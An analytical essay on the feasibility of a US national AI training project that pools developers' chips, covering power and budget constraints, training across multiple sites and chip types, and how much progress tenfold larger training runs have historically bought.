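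The correction from 7.4 to 18.5 gigawatts weakens Epoch AI's claim that power would hardly slow the project down. Energy companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that had not been planned in 2021. That would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. As an alternative, Epoch AI suggested expanding one of two large sites, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking power from nearby plants. The government could do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders ahead of others. Epoch AI calculated that this would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, but at 18.5 gigawatts it would take about 10% or 29%.

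Getting so much power to one place by 2027 would be harder than paying for it. Epoch AI put the cost of the power plants at about $8 billion, or $20 billion after the correction, a small part of a three-year budget of $730 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, half the corrected figure for 2027.

The largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list around the middle of 2026 had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would have a little under 4 gigawatts at the end of 2027. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

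A project could reduce the power it needs by training for longer. The Epoch AI study that projected a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 estimated that the run would need only 6 gigawatts, partly because it assumed better chips and partly because it assumed a run three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent training Llama 3.1. If Berg and Ho's run took 200 days instead of 100, it would need about 9 gigawatts and half as many chips, but it would finish later. The project could also spread the run over many sites. Berg and Ho considered a single site because it is the worst case for power.

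### The budget against private spending

An Apollo-sized budget now looks small next to what private firms plan to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) collects the capital spending plans that the four largest builders of data centers gave in October. For 2026, Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. The total of $720 to $740 billion is about three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed for the national project. The four have raised their plans since January by roughly $80 to $100 billion, more than a third of that budget.

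The comparison somewhat overstates the firms' AI spending, because part of the money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and construction abroad. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in the United States alone at just under $600 billion in 2026. The Epoch AI data center page puts investment in data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, counting only the part of computer spending that is above its earlier trend. Apollo peaked at 0.8% of GDP, so private investment was larger on each of these measures. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the big cloud companies alone to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

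If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of Goldman's figure of $600 billion, American AI investment would rise by about 40%. Sales of new computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a 40% increase would equal four to five months of ordinary growth, and only if manufacturers could deliver the extra chips.

A national project might not be able to buy all its chips on top of those that private firms already order. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is $430 billion a year, and if three-quarters of it comes from the United States, American buyers already spend about $320 billion a year. Berg and Ho had projected an average of $230 billion. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies have grown from $119 billion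 to $390 billion in two quarters, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory. A government can have its orders filled first, but with supply this tight, many of its chips would come out of orders that private firms had already placed.

Government money would matter more if private investors pulled back, and there are signs of strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. But Epoch AI concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. For now, the government could add more by ordering owners to combine their chips, speeding up permits, and giving data centers priority access to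 electricity than by spending money.

### What could delay the run

Berg and Ho list several reasons to doubt their estimate, including that a war over Taiwan might prompt the national project, in which case Nvidia could probably not supply all the hardware. They add that a war could make the government push harder. The chips already in the country would still work, though, so pooling them would be the quickest way to a much larger run while new deliveries were cut off. A war would therefore make the run smaller than they forecast but might increase a merged project's advantage over any single firm.

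Berg and Ho also warn that engineers can't jump straight to a run 500 times larger. Developers must first train a series of smaller models, one after another, to check that their methods still work as the scale grows. They think this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and staff effort than expected. Once the project had all its chips, a trial a tenth as large as the final run would take only ten days. But engineers would also need time to study each result and fix what went wrong, and they couldn't test the full system until it was built.

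Epoch AI also worries that a surge in demand would raise hardware prices. One Apollo-sized annual budget would include $195 billion for hardware, about 45% of Nvidia's current yearly data center revenue. Nvidia already keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, which suggests that buyers are competing for its chips and that it could charge more. If prices rose by a quarter, the same budget would buy a fifth fewer chips.

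Another Epoch AI essay also gives reason to doubt the schedule. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, because the developer must wait for larger data centers, then power plants, and eventually new chip factories. A very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. By this estimate, a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, and Berg and Ho's project spends more than twice that in three years. The essay mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten the wait, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. It still predicts that compute growth will slow.

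Private firms have since invested far more than $300 billion, and chip supply has so far kept growing quickly despite the long waits, although much of the supply arriving now comes from factories that companies planned years ago. Epoch AI reports that growth in new capacity slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that any further slowdown is not yet statistically significant.

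### The forecast in late 2026

Berg and Ho's chip forecast now looks too low. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including some 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will sell about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, bringing the total to roughly 137 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projected 100 million by the end of 2027.

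*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in its data. Assuming that share and three months to install each chip, the country has about 30 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026. This count includes TPUs and Amazon's chips, so the number of Nvidia chips is lower. Still, the total is about a year ahead of Berg and Ho's forecast of 27 million for the end of 2027.

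In principle, a government that took over every AI chip in the country now could finish a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the spring of 2027. Under the same assumptions, about 80 million chips would be running by the end of 2027, enough for more than 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

Known training runs have not grown as fast as the supply of chips. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If runs had grown fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest would be ten times that size by the end of 2026. Developers publish little about their newest models, so they may have trained larger ones that outsiders cannot measure. They may also have preferred to use their new chips for other work.

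The federal government has not started the project that Berg and Ho imagined. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

If Congress approved an Apollo-sized budget at the start of 2027, the project would have one year to buy chips instead of three. At the prices Berg and Ho assumed for that year, it could buy about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The run could start only after the last chips were installed. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the original date, the project would have to use chips that private companies already own. Those chips are spread across many sites, and the largest that Epoch AI listed around the middle of 2026 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 2% of the country's total at the end of that year.

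## One training run across several sites and kinds of chip

A pooled project would control chips from at least three makers, some of them thousands of kilometers apart. Developers have already trained single models across more than one data center, so distance alone doesn't rule out a pooled run. The difficulty depends on what data the chips have to send one another and how often.

### What the chips send one another

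A single H100 at 40% utilization would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier model wouldn't fit in its memory. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, using a combination of three methods.

Tensor parallelism splits one large multiplication among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers, which are successive stages of the calculation. Both methods require the chips to exchange activations, the intermediate results for a piece of text, many times for each parameter update. Even short delays add up, so engineers keep these chips close together.

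Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each group computes a gradient, a list that shows which way to adjust every parameter and how strongly. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, but the groups exchange it only once per adjustment, which makes data parallelism the natural way to split a run between distant sites. Still, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips in ordinary pre-training exchange updates several times a second, and a group that finishes early has to wait for the rest.

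Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a program scores the model's answers, needs much less coordination. Most of the chips generate answers, and a smaller group updates the parameters. The chips generating answers need a recent copy of the parameters and send back only text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes an asynchronous version in which these chips keep working with a copy that is often two to five updates old, so slow links barely delay them.

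The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in this way, using answers from more than 800 machines across the internet. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the model. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, so the method remains unproven over long distances at frontier size. The data transfers still look manageable. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 20 terabytes, which one 800-gigabit-per-second optical channel can carry in a little over three minutes.

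### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt network

Pre-training is the harder case, and Epoch AI tested its limits in a study of a 10-gigawatt run. In this hypothetical setup, new data centers sit next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects the data centers. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

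How often the sites must communicate depends on the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each adjustment to the model. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a critical size extra text adds little. Epoch AI estimates this size at 1.1 billion tokens for its run. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens into such batches gives 1.8 million adjustments, or one every 4.8 seconds over 100 days. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must complete each exchange of gradients in under a quarter of a second.

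Light in fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). Links of 6 petabits per second can send it in about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the data centers without chips. Epoch AI's budget has no separate entry for the roughly 345,000 optical transceivers the design needs to send and receive the light. If each cost $5,000, they would add $1.7 billion, which is still small next to the price of the buildings and chips. Epoch AI gives no construction time for the fiber but expects the permits for interstate construction to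 be complex.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with at most 63 million tokens per batch. With batches that small, the sites would have to adjust the model every 0.27 seconds, and a 5% allowance would be 14 milliseconds, less time than light takes to travel 4,800 km. Epoch AI relies on research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. Scaling DeepSeek's batch by that rule gives about 730 million tokens, so Epoch AI's figure is plausible, but it is an extrapolation well beyond any published run.

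The study also assumes that engineers have solved the coordination problems inside each site. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that runs of up to three months become inefficient past about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data within and between chips starts to take up most of the time. The 10-gigawatt run would be 2.5 times that size, and Berg and Ho's national project ten times. The limit would also apply to a run on a single huge campus.

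A run on the chips that the five developers held at the end of 2025 would stay below it. Two million H100-equivalents, about a third of their total, could perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. Epoch AI's assumptions then give a model of 32 trillion parameters and one adjustment every seven seconds. Such a run would need far less bandwidth:

| Exchange between sites | Bandwidth per link | Fiber needed |
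|---|---|---|
| Full gradient every step, at most 5% delay | 1.6 petabits per second | 30 pairs |
| Full gradient every step, at most 50% delay | 0.15 petabits per second | 3 pairs |
| One twenty-fourth of the parameters every step, in the background | 3 terabits per second | 4 channels on one pair |

A standard cable holds 144 fiber pairs, so a project might be able to lease enough fiber from telephone and cable companies on some routes. On the others it would have to dig trenches for new cable, and getting the permits could take longer than the construction.

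### What developers have done across sites

OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had pre-trained the model in several data centers at once. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split its Gemini 2.5 run across several nearby buildings; Epoch guesses there were two to four. In May 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, with two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its AI data centers in different regions so that they can train large models together.

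In each case one company controls both ends of the link and can plan its network, software and schedule together. Rival developers' sites lack this common design. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies' runs across their own clusters from community projects on the open internet. A merged project would be more like the large companies' runs, since it would have big sites and could pay for private fiber.

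Data parallelism also puts a full copy of the model at every site. A run across 20 sites would give spies 20 places to try to steal it, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's security argument for a national project.

Building larger sites would reduce the need to split a training run. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the leading developers' total computing stocks have grown even faster, and a run on two million H100-equivalents would have needed at least three sites the size of the largest one in mid-2026.

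### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers can also reduce the bandwidth needed by letting each site train alone for a while. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site starts from the same parameters, makes up to several hundred adjustments using its own text, and then sends the total change. A second calculation averages the sites' changes and gives some weight to the direction of earlier rounds. All sites restart from the result. Exchanging changes once every 500 adjustments, rather than after each one, cuts traffic 500-fold.

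The sites' copies drift apart in the meantime, so the average is worse than what constant exchange would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the central weakness of the method. According to research that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 at 10,000 sites. On the same curve, using five sites is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.4. If each developer's chips formed one site, this loss would reduce the five developers' pooling factor from 3.5 to about 2.6.

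Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, shows a smaller loss. Each site sends one piece of the model at a time to a central program that doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports scores similar to those from ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters. On text benchmarks, a model of 2 billion parameters scored 54.4 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 55.1 with data parallelism after a short run with eight sites, and 64.9 against 64.5 after a run 50 times longer. Training on ten times as much text raised the data-parallel model's score by 6.7 points, so a loss equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in training text would have lowered the score by a little over one point. The loss therefore seems to shrink or vanish in longer runs, though differences of a few tenths could be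 chance.

The evidence after further training is more mixed. One model scored lower on a test of general knowledge with Decoupled DiLoCo than with the ordinary method (18.6 against 21.4), but much higher in math. Douillard and colleagues saw slightly worse results with 16 sites, but they expect the gap to shrink with larger models and longer runs.

They also trained a model of 12 billion parameters across the United States, with one site in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run went more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The longer paper concedes that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because nobody would start a large conventional run without reserving more bandwidth.

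Tolerating chip failures may matter more to a pooled run than bandwidth. When every chip must finish before the next step, one failure can stop them all, and larger runs have more failures. Google simulated training on chips that each fail about once a year. With ordinary data parallelism that can drop broken machines, a run on 300,000 chips spent 80% of its time on useful work and a run on 1.2 million spent 58%, so quadrupling the chips produced only 2.9 times as much useful work. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the figures were 96% and 88%, and quadrupling the chips produced 3.7 times as much. The failure rate is an assumption, but the simulation shows how a merger could lose part of its advantage in chips.

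Other work from 2026 tries to eliminate the time sites spend waiting for an exchange to finish. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two sets of parameters and swaps them, so that chips can train on one while the network averages updates for the other. It had the lowest error among methods that overlap training and averaging, but the tests covered only models of up to half a billion parameters and 16 groups of chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with approximate averaging, which copes better with broken connections, and it trains models about as well as DiLoCo.

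All of these tests are tiny by frontier standards. In its largest comparison with a stated amount of text, Google trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly 17,000 times as much. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was training a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet, on a network with about 1/300 of the training speed of a leading data center. Google's researchers argue that the method works better relative to ordinary training as models grow. If they are right, the small tests understate how well it would work at frontier scale, but a project would need a large, expensive test to find out.

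### Chips from different makers

OpenAI, Meta and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, Google DeepMind on Google's TPUs, and Anthropic on both plus Amazon's Trainium. Each family of chips is networked differently. Nvidia links 72 GPUs tightly in a rack and joins the racks with a conventional network, while Google wires thousands of TPUs directly to their neighbors in a grid. Each family also has its own compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, and the makers' 8-bit number formats differ in detail. A program tuned for one chip may run slowly or not at all on another.

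They could avoid most of this by using only one kind of chip at each site. With data parallelism, each site can split the model in the way that suits its hardware, and only gradients cross between sites. The chips can train with 8-bit numbers and still send 16-bit gradients in a format that all three support, as Epoch AI's study assumes for its own chips. Faster sites would get a larger share of each batch, so that all finish together. Tiny rounding differences would make the copies of the model drift apart, but the sites could correct this by occasionally copying the parameters from one of them. The engineers would still have to write training code for each chip and check that the versions give the same answers, and a small mistake in one version could corrupt the gradient for every site.

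Douillard and colleagues at Google tried a mild form of mixing, training a model of 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's own TPUs. The slowest groups of chips were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. When no group waited, this rose to 100%, but the score on image tasks dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. Having the central program wait briefly for slower groups kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0. Both generations come from one company and use the same compiler, so the experiment provides evidence about differences in speed but little about differences in software.

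Dividing the work by chip type would avoid the problem. A project could pre-train on Nvidia's chips alone, and use the TPUs and Trainium chips to generate answers for reinforcement learning or synthetic training text. The Nvidia chips would send parameters to the other chips and receive text back. The two groups' arithmetic wouldn't have to match exactly, because in asynchronous reinforcement learning the training chips process each answer again with the latest parameters before adjusting the model. Engineers would still need a fast program for running the model on each type of chip, but Anthropic already runs its models on all three.

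This choice makes the pre-training run smaller. By Epoch AI's September figures, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 55% of the five developers' 6.13 million and only 1.9 times what OpenAI had alone.

### How much of the pool one run could use

In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a company could gather 10 to 40% of the available chips or power for one run. For power, it guessed that the largest company would hold a third of the American supply and could give 80% of that share to training. Pooling would remove the limit set by a single company's share, but the run would then have to work across distant sites and different kinds of chip.

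Three fractions give a rough estimate. The first is the share of chips that the project can free from serving users and running experiments. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so 50% is a reasonable middle value, and Epoch AI's 80% is a high one. The second is the share at sites large enough to be worth linking. About 89% of xAI's chips were at two sites, but Anthropic's largest campus held about 40% of the company's total. The third is the share of chips that the project can use for pre-training, which is 55% if it uses only Nvidia's and 100% if it can use every kind.

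| Scenario | Free | At large sites | Usable type | Share of pool | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 55% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Middle, Nvidia only | 50% | 65% | 55% | 18% | 1.1 |
| Middle, all types | 50% | 65% | 100% | 33% | 2.0 |
| High | 80% | 90% | 100% | 72% | 4.4 |

The two middle scenarios are the most plausible, and in them one pre-training run could use between a fifth and a third of the pool. Under the same middle assumptions, OpenAI alone could have put about 0.6 million H100-equivalents into a run. The project's run would be twice as large with only Nvidia's chips and 3.5 times as large with all kinds of chip, before any loss from failures or less frequent exchanges. Reinforcement learning could use more of the pool, since smaller sites and other kinds of chip can be used to generate answers.

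The engineering time is harder to estimate than the number of chips, because the closest precedents are either small or secret. Google took more than two years to get from the first DiLoCo paper to training a 12-billion-parameter model across the country, though that was an unhurried research program. Getting different developers' chips to run one trained model might take three to six months, since each developer already runs models on its own hardware. A pre-training run across the Nvidia sites would need fast links, a common codebase and progressively larger trial runs, which could take nine to 18 months. Adding TPUs and Trainium to the same run might take one to two years. These are guesses, and an emergency might shorten the times.

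During those months the project couldn't train a larger model than its biggest member could on its own. Afterwards, the run on Nvidia's chips alone would put it about six months ahead of a leader whose supply of chips grows fourfold a year. The full pooling factor would give roughly twice that head start.

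## What a tenfold larger training run has bought

How long a merged project would stay ahead depends on how fast training runs would have grown without it. If runs grow by a factor g each year, they are g^t times as large after t years. Setting g^t equal to the size of the jump and solving for t gives the time that a one-time jump is worth:

years of growth = ln(jump) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

A tenfold jump in training compute equals 1.4 years of growth (ln 10 / ln 5) if runs grow fivefold a year, the current trend for frontier language models. At fourfold growth, roughly the pace at which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, it equals 1.7 years. If runs only doubled each year, it would equal 3.3 years.

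Merging the five developers would multiply the leader's chips by only three or four, which is worth eight to ten months at fivefold growth.

| Yearly growth | Threefold jump | Fourfold jump | Tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 4x | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2x | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.5x | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

### Why a jump is worth more when growth slows

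A project with 3.5 times its rival's compute keeps that ratio as long as both grow at the same rate, but the slower they grow, the longer its lead in time. The rival would take nine months to reach the project's current level if its compute grew fivefold a year, and 22 months if it doubled each year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Multiplied together, these account for the fivefold annual growth in training runs. If developers stopped raising their budgets, runs would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5-fold a year. Merging the five developers would then be equivalent to about three years of growth.

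Developers have also made runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this, and says compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about threefold, and a tenfold jump would equal 2.1 years of growth instead of 1.4. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed that growth would slow to about 3.5-fold a year, partly because a developer that starts a very long run can't use any better methods it discovers during it.

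All this helps the case for merging only if growth would have slowed anyway, and not because the merger drove investors away.

The formula also does not predict what the larger model could do. The best public evidence on that is a model that OpenAI trained with about ten times the pre-training compute of its predecessor.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, a tenfold larger run would have taken 17 months, so OpenAI's pace was closer to 3.3-fold a year. The gap was probably longer than OpenAI had planned. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 was originally an attempt to build it.

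Some of the difficulty came from the size of the run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that the company split the run between data centers because no single cluster had enough compute, and that it had to combine many separate streams of work in a short time. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes him as saying that the next tenfold jump would need better fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when machines fail.

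Epoch AI estimates that the final run cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. It calculated the cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the hourly price of a GPU. It had better evidence about the cluster size and run length than about the number of FLOP, so the tenfold figure for compute is less certain than it sounds.

The larger model was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for its smaller model GPT-4o.

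Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. From OpenAI's point of view, he said, "this is a big disaster".

GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as anyone should have expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tests this with a natural experiment. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably changed little over those months, so most of the difference between the models should come from their compute. tmychow extended the relationship between compute and benchmark scores to a run ten times the size of GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the predicted scores.

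This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the extra compute, because OpenAI had almost two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that better pre-training methods cut the compute needed for a given prediction error about threefold a year, which would be about eightfold over 23 months. If GPT-4.5 benefited from all of that, its effective compute was about 80 times GPT-4's, and it should have landed well above a line drawn for a tenfold increase in compute.

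Greenblatt gives another reason why GPT-4.5 may have looked worse than it was. He thinks it was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but that OpenAI hadn't trained it very effectively with reinforcement learning, because that is inconvenient at such a size. He makes a similar point about xAI's Grok 3, the other very large run of that time, which also didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. xAI probably had weaker methods than its rivals, and it seems to have made Grok 3 smaller than the best size for its training budget, perhaps to make it cheaper to run.

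### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model not to use more than the one before it. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Then they developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds only 2% to the run's compute, while tripling pre-training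 almost triples the total.

In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is rough and varies by benchmark.

That explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which take longer and use more chips on a larger model. Anthropic was also already ahead in coding. The smaller run saved compute only in the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

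A merged project with several times OpenAI's chips could have run more of these experiments in parallel. It would still have had to wait for results before planning the next experiments, and more chips would not have supplied the missing data.

### Whether a year of compute growth is a year of progress

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold growth a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used much more compute but didn't clearly beat the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in Willison (2025). Its cost was perhaps a tenth of GPT-4.5's.

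Progress did not slow in the meantime. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

A jump in training compute therefore brings less progress than the formula suggests, because better methods supply a large part of each year's improvement. To account for this, the formula has to use the yearly growth in effective compute. Greenblatt's estimate, published by Redwood Research, is that methods improved about 4.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by his 3.5-fold growth in training compute gives about 16-fold a year. Epoch's fivefold growth in compute and threefold gain in efficiency give 15-fold, so the choice of source makes little difference.

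At 16-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase in compute equals ten months of progress. Pooling would increase compute 3.5-fold, which equals a little over five months of progress. Counting compute alone, which grows fivefold a year, the same increase equals nine months.

This may be too low. Greenblatt notes that some improvements in methods help more at larger scale, so a merged project might get extra value from its size. Developers also need compute to discover new methods. But Greenblatt believed that most of the progress in the two years to May 2025 came from better methods, and that a model trained with only GPT-4's compute and the newest techniques wouldn't be much worse than the best models of the day. If so, even five months may be too high for a run from that period.

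### Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

The techniques that made GPT-5 possible may not produce much better results in a much larger run. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues this in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

The charts showed o1's scores on AIME, a difficult American high school math contest. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning during training, and the other showed the effect of more inference, which here means letting the finished model think longer. About 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%, about half as much. Ord concluded that developers must increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more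 inference.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning and inference with pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times more pre-training helps as much as about 1,000 times more inference. Under Ord's rule, matching that gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Ten times more pre-training would help as much as letting the old model think about 32 times longer, while ten times more reinforcement learning would help only as much as letting it think about three times longer. The pooling factor of 3.5 would equal 6.5 times more thinking if the project used the extra compute for pre-training, and 1.9 times more if it used it for reinforcement learning.

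In Ord's view, reinforcement learning seemed to deliver gains for little extra compute only because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run about 9% larger. Once the two stages are equal, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. He expected most later gains to come from models that think longer, which takes more compute each time a user asks a question.

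Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer answers, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on a task that a model can already solve. It disagreed about how long the costs last and how reliable Ord's rule is.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although its tokens were more expensive, the total cost was still about threefold lower. Epoch concedes that such gains may look larger on benchmarks than in real use, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

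Ord's rule also comes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and the slope depends heavily on the method. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would make reinforcement learning as good as inference. But the study used far less compute than o1, so it shows only that the slope can change.

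Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking. The o1 charts can't measure that, because they compare scores on the same contest.

Greenblatt was more optimistic than Ord in May 2025. He expected performance on practical tasks such as software engineering to keep improving steadily through at least another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He thought the immediate limit was the number of useful environments, the tasks and automatic scoring programs that a model practices on. A project with more chips could use them if models can write these environments, but would soon run out of good practice material if people have to write them by hand.

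By late 2026, developers can probably no longer scale up post-training cheaply. In September 2025, one estimate put the growth of post-training compute at tenfold every four months, and Epoch AI calculated that developers couldn't keep up their pace for much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up most of the cost of a run. After that, each further improvement from reinforcement learning would need a much larger total budget. Extra chips would then matter more than they did for GPT-5, even if each tenfold increase in compute helps less than it once did.

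### Larger runs in 2026

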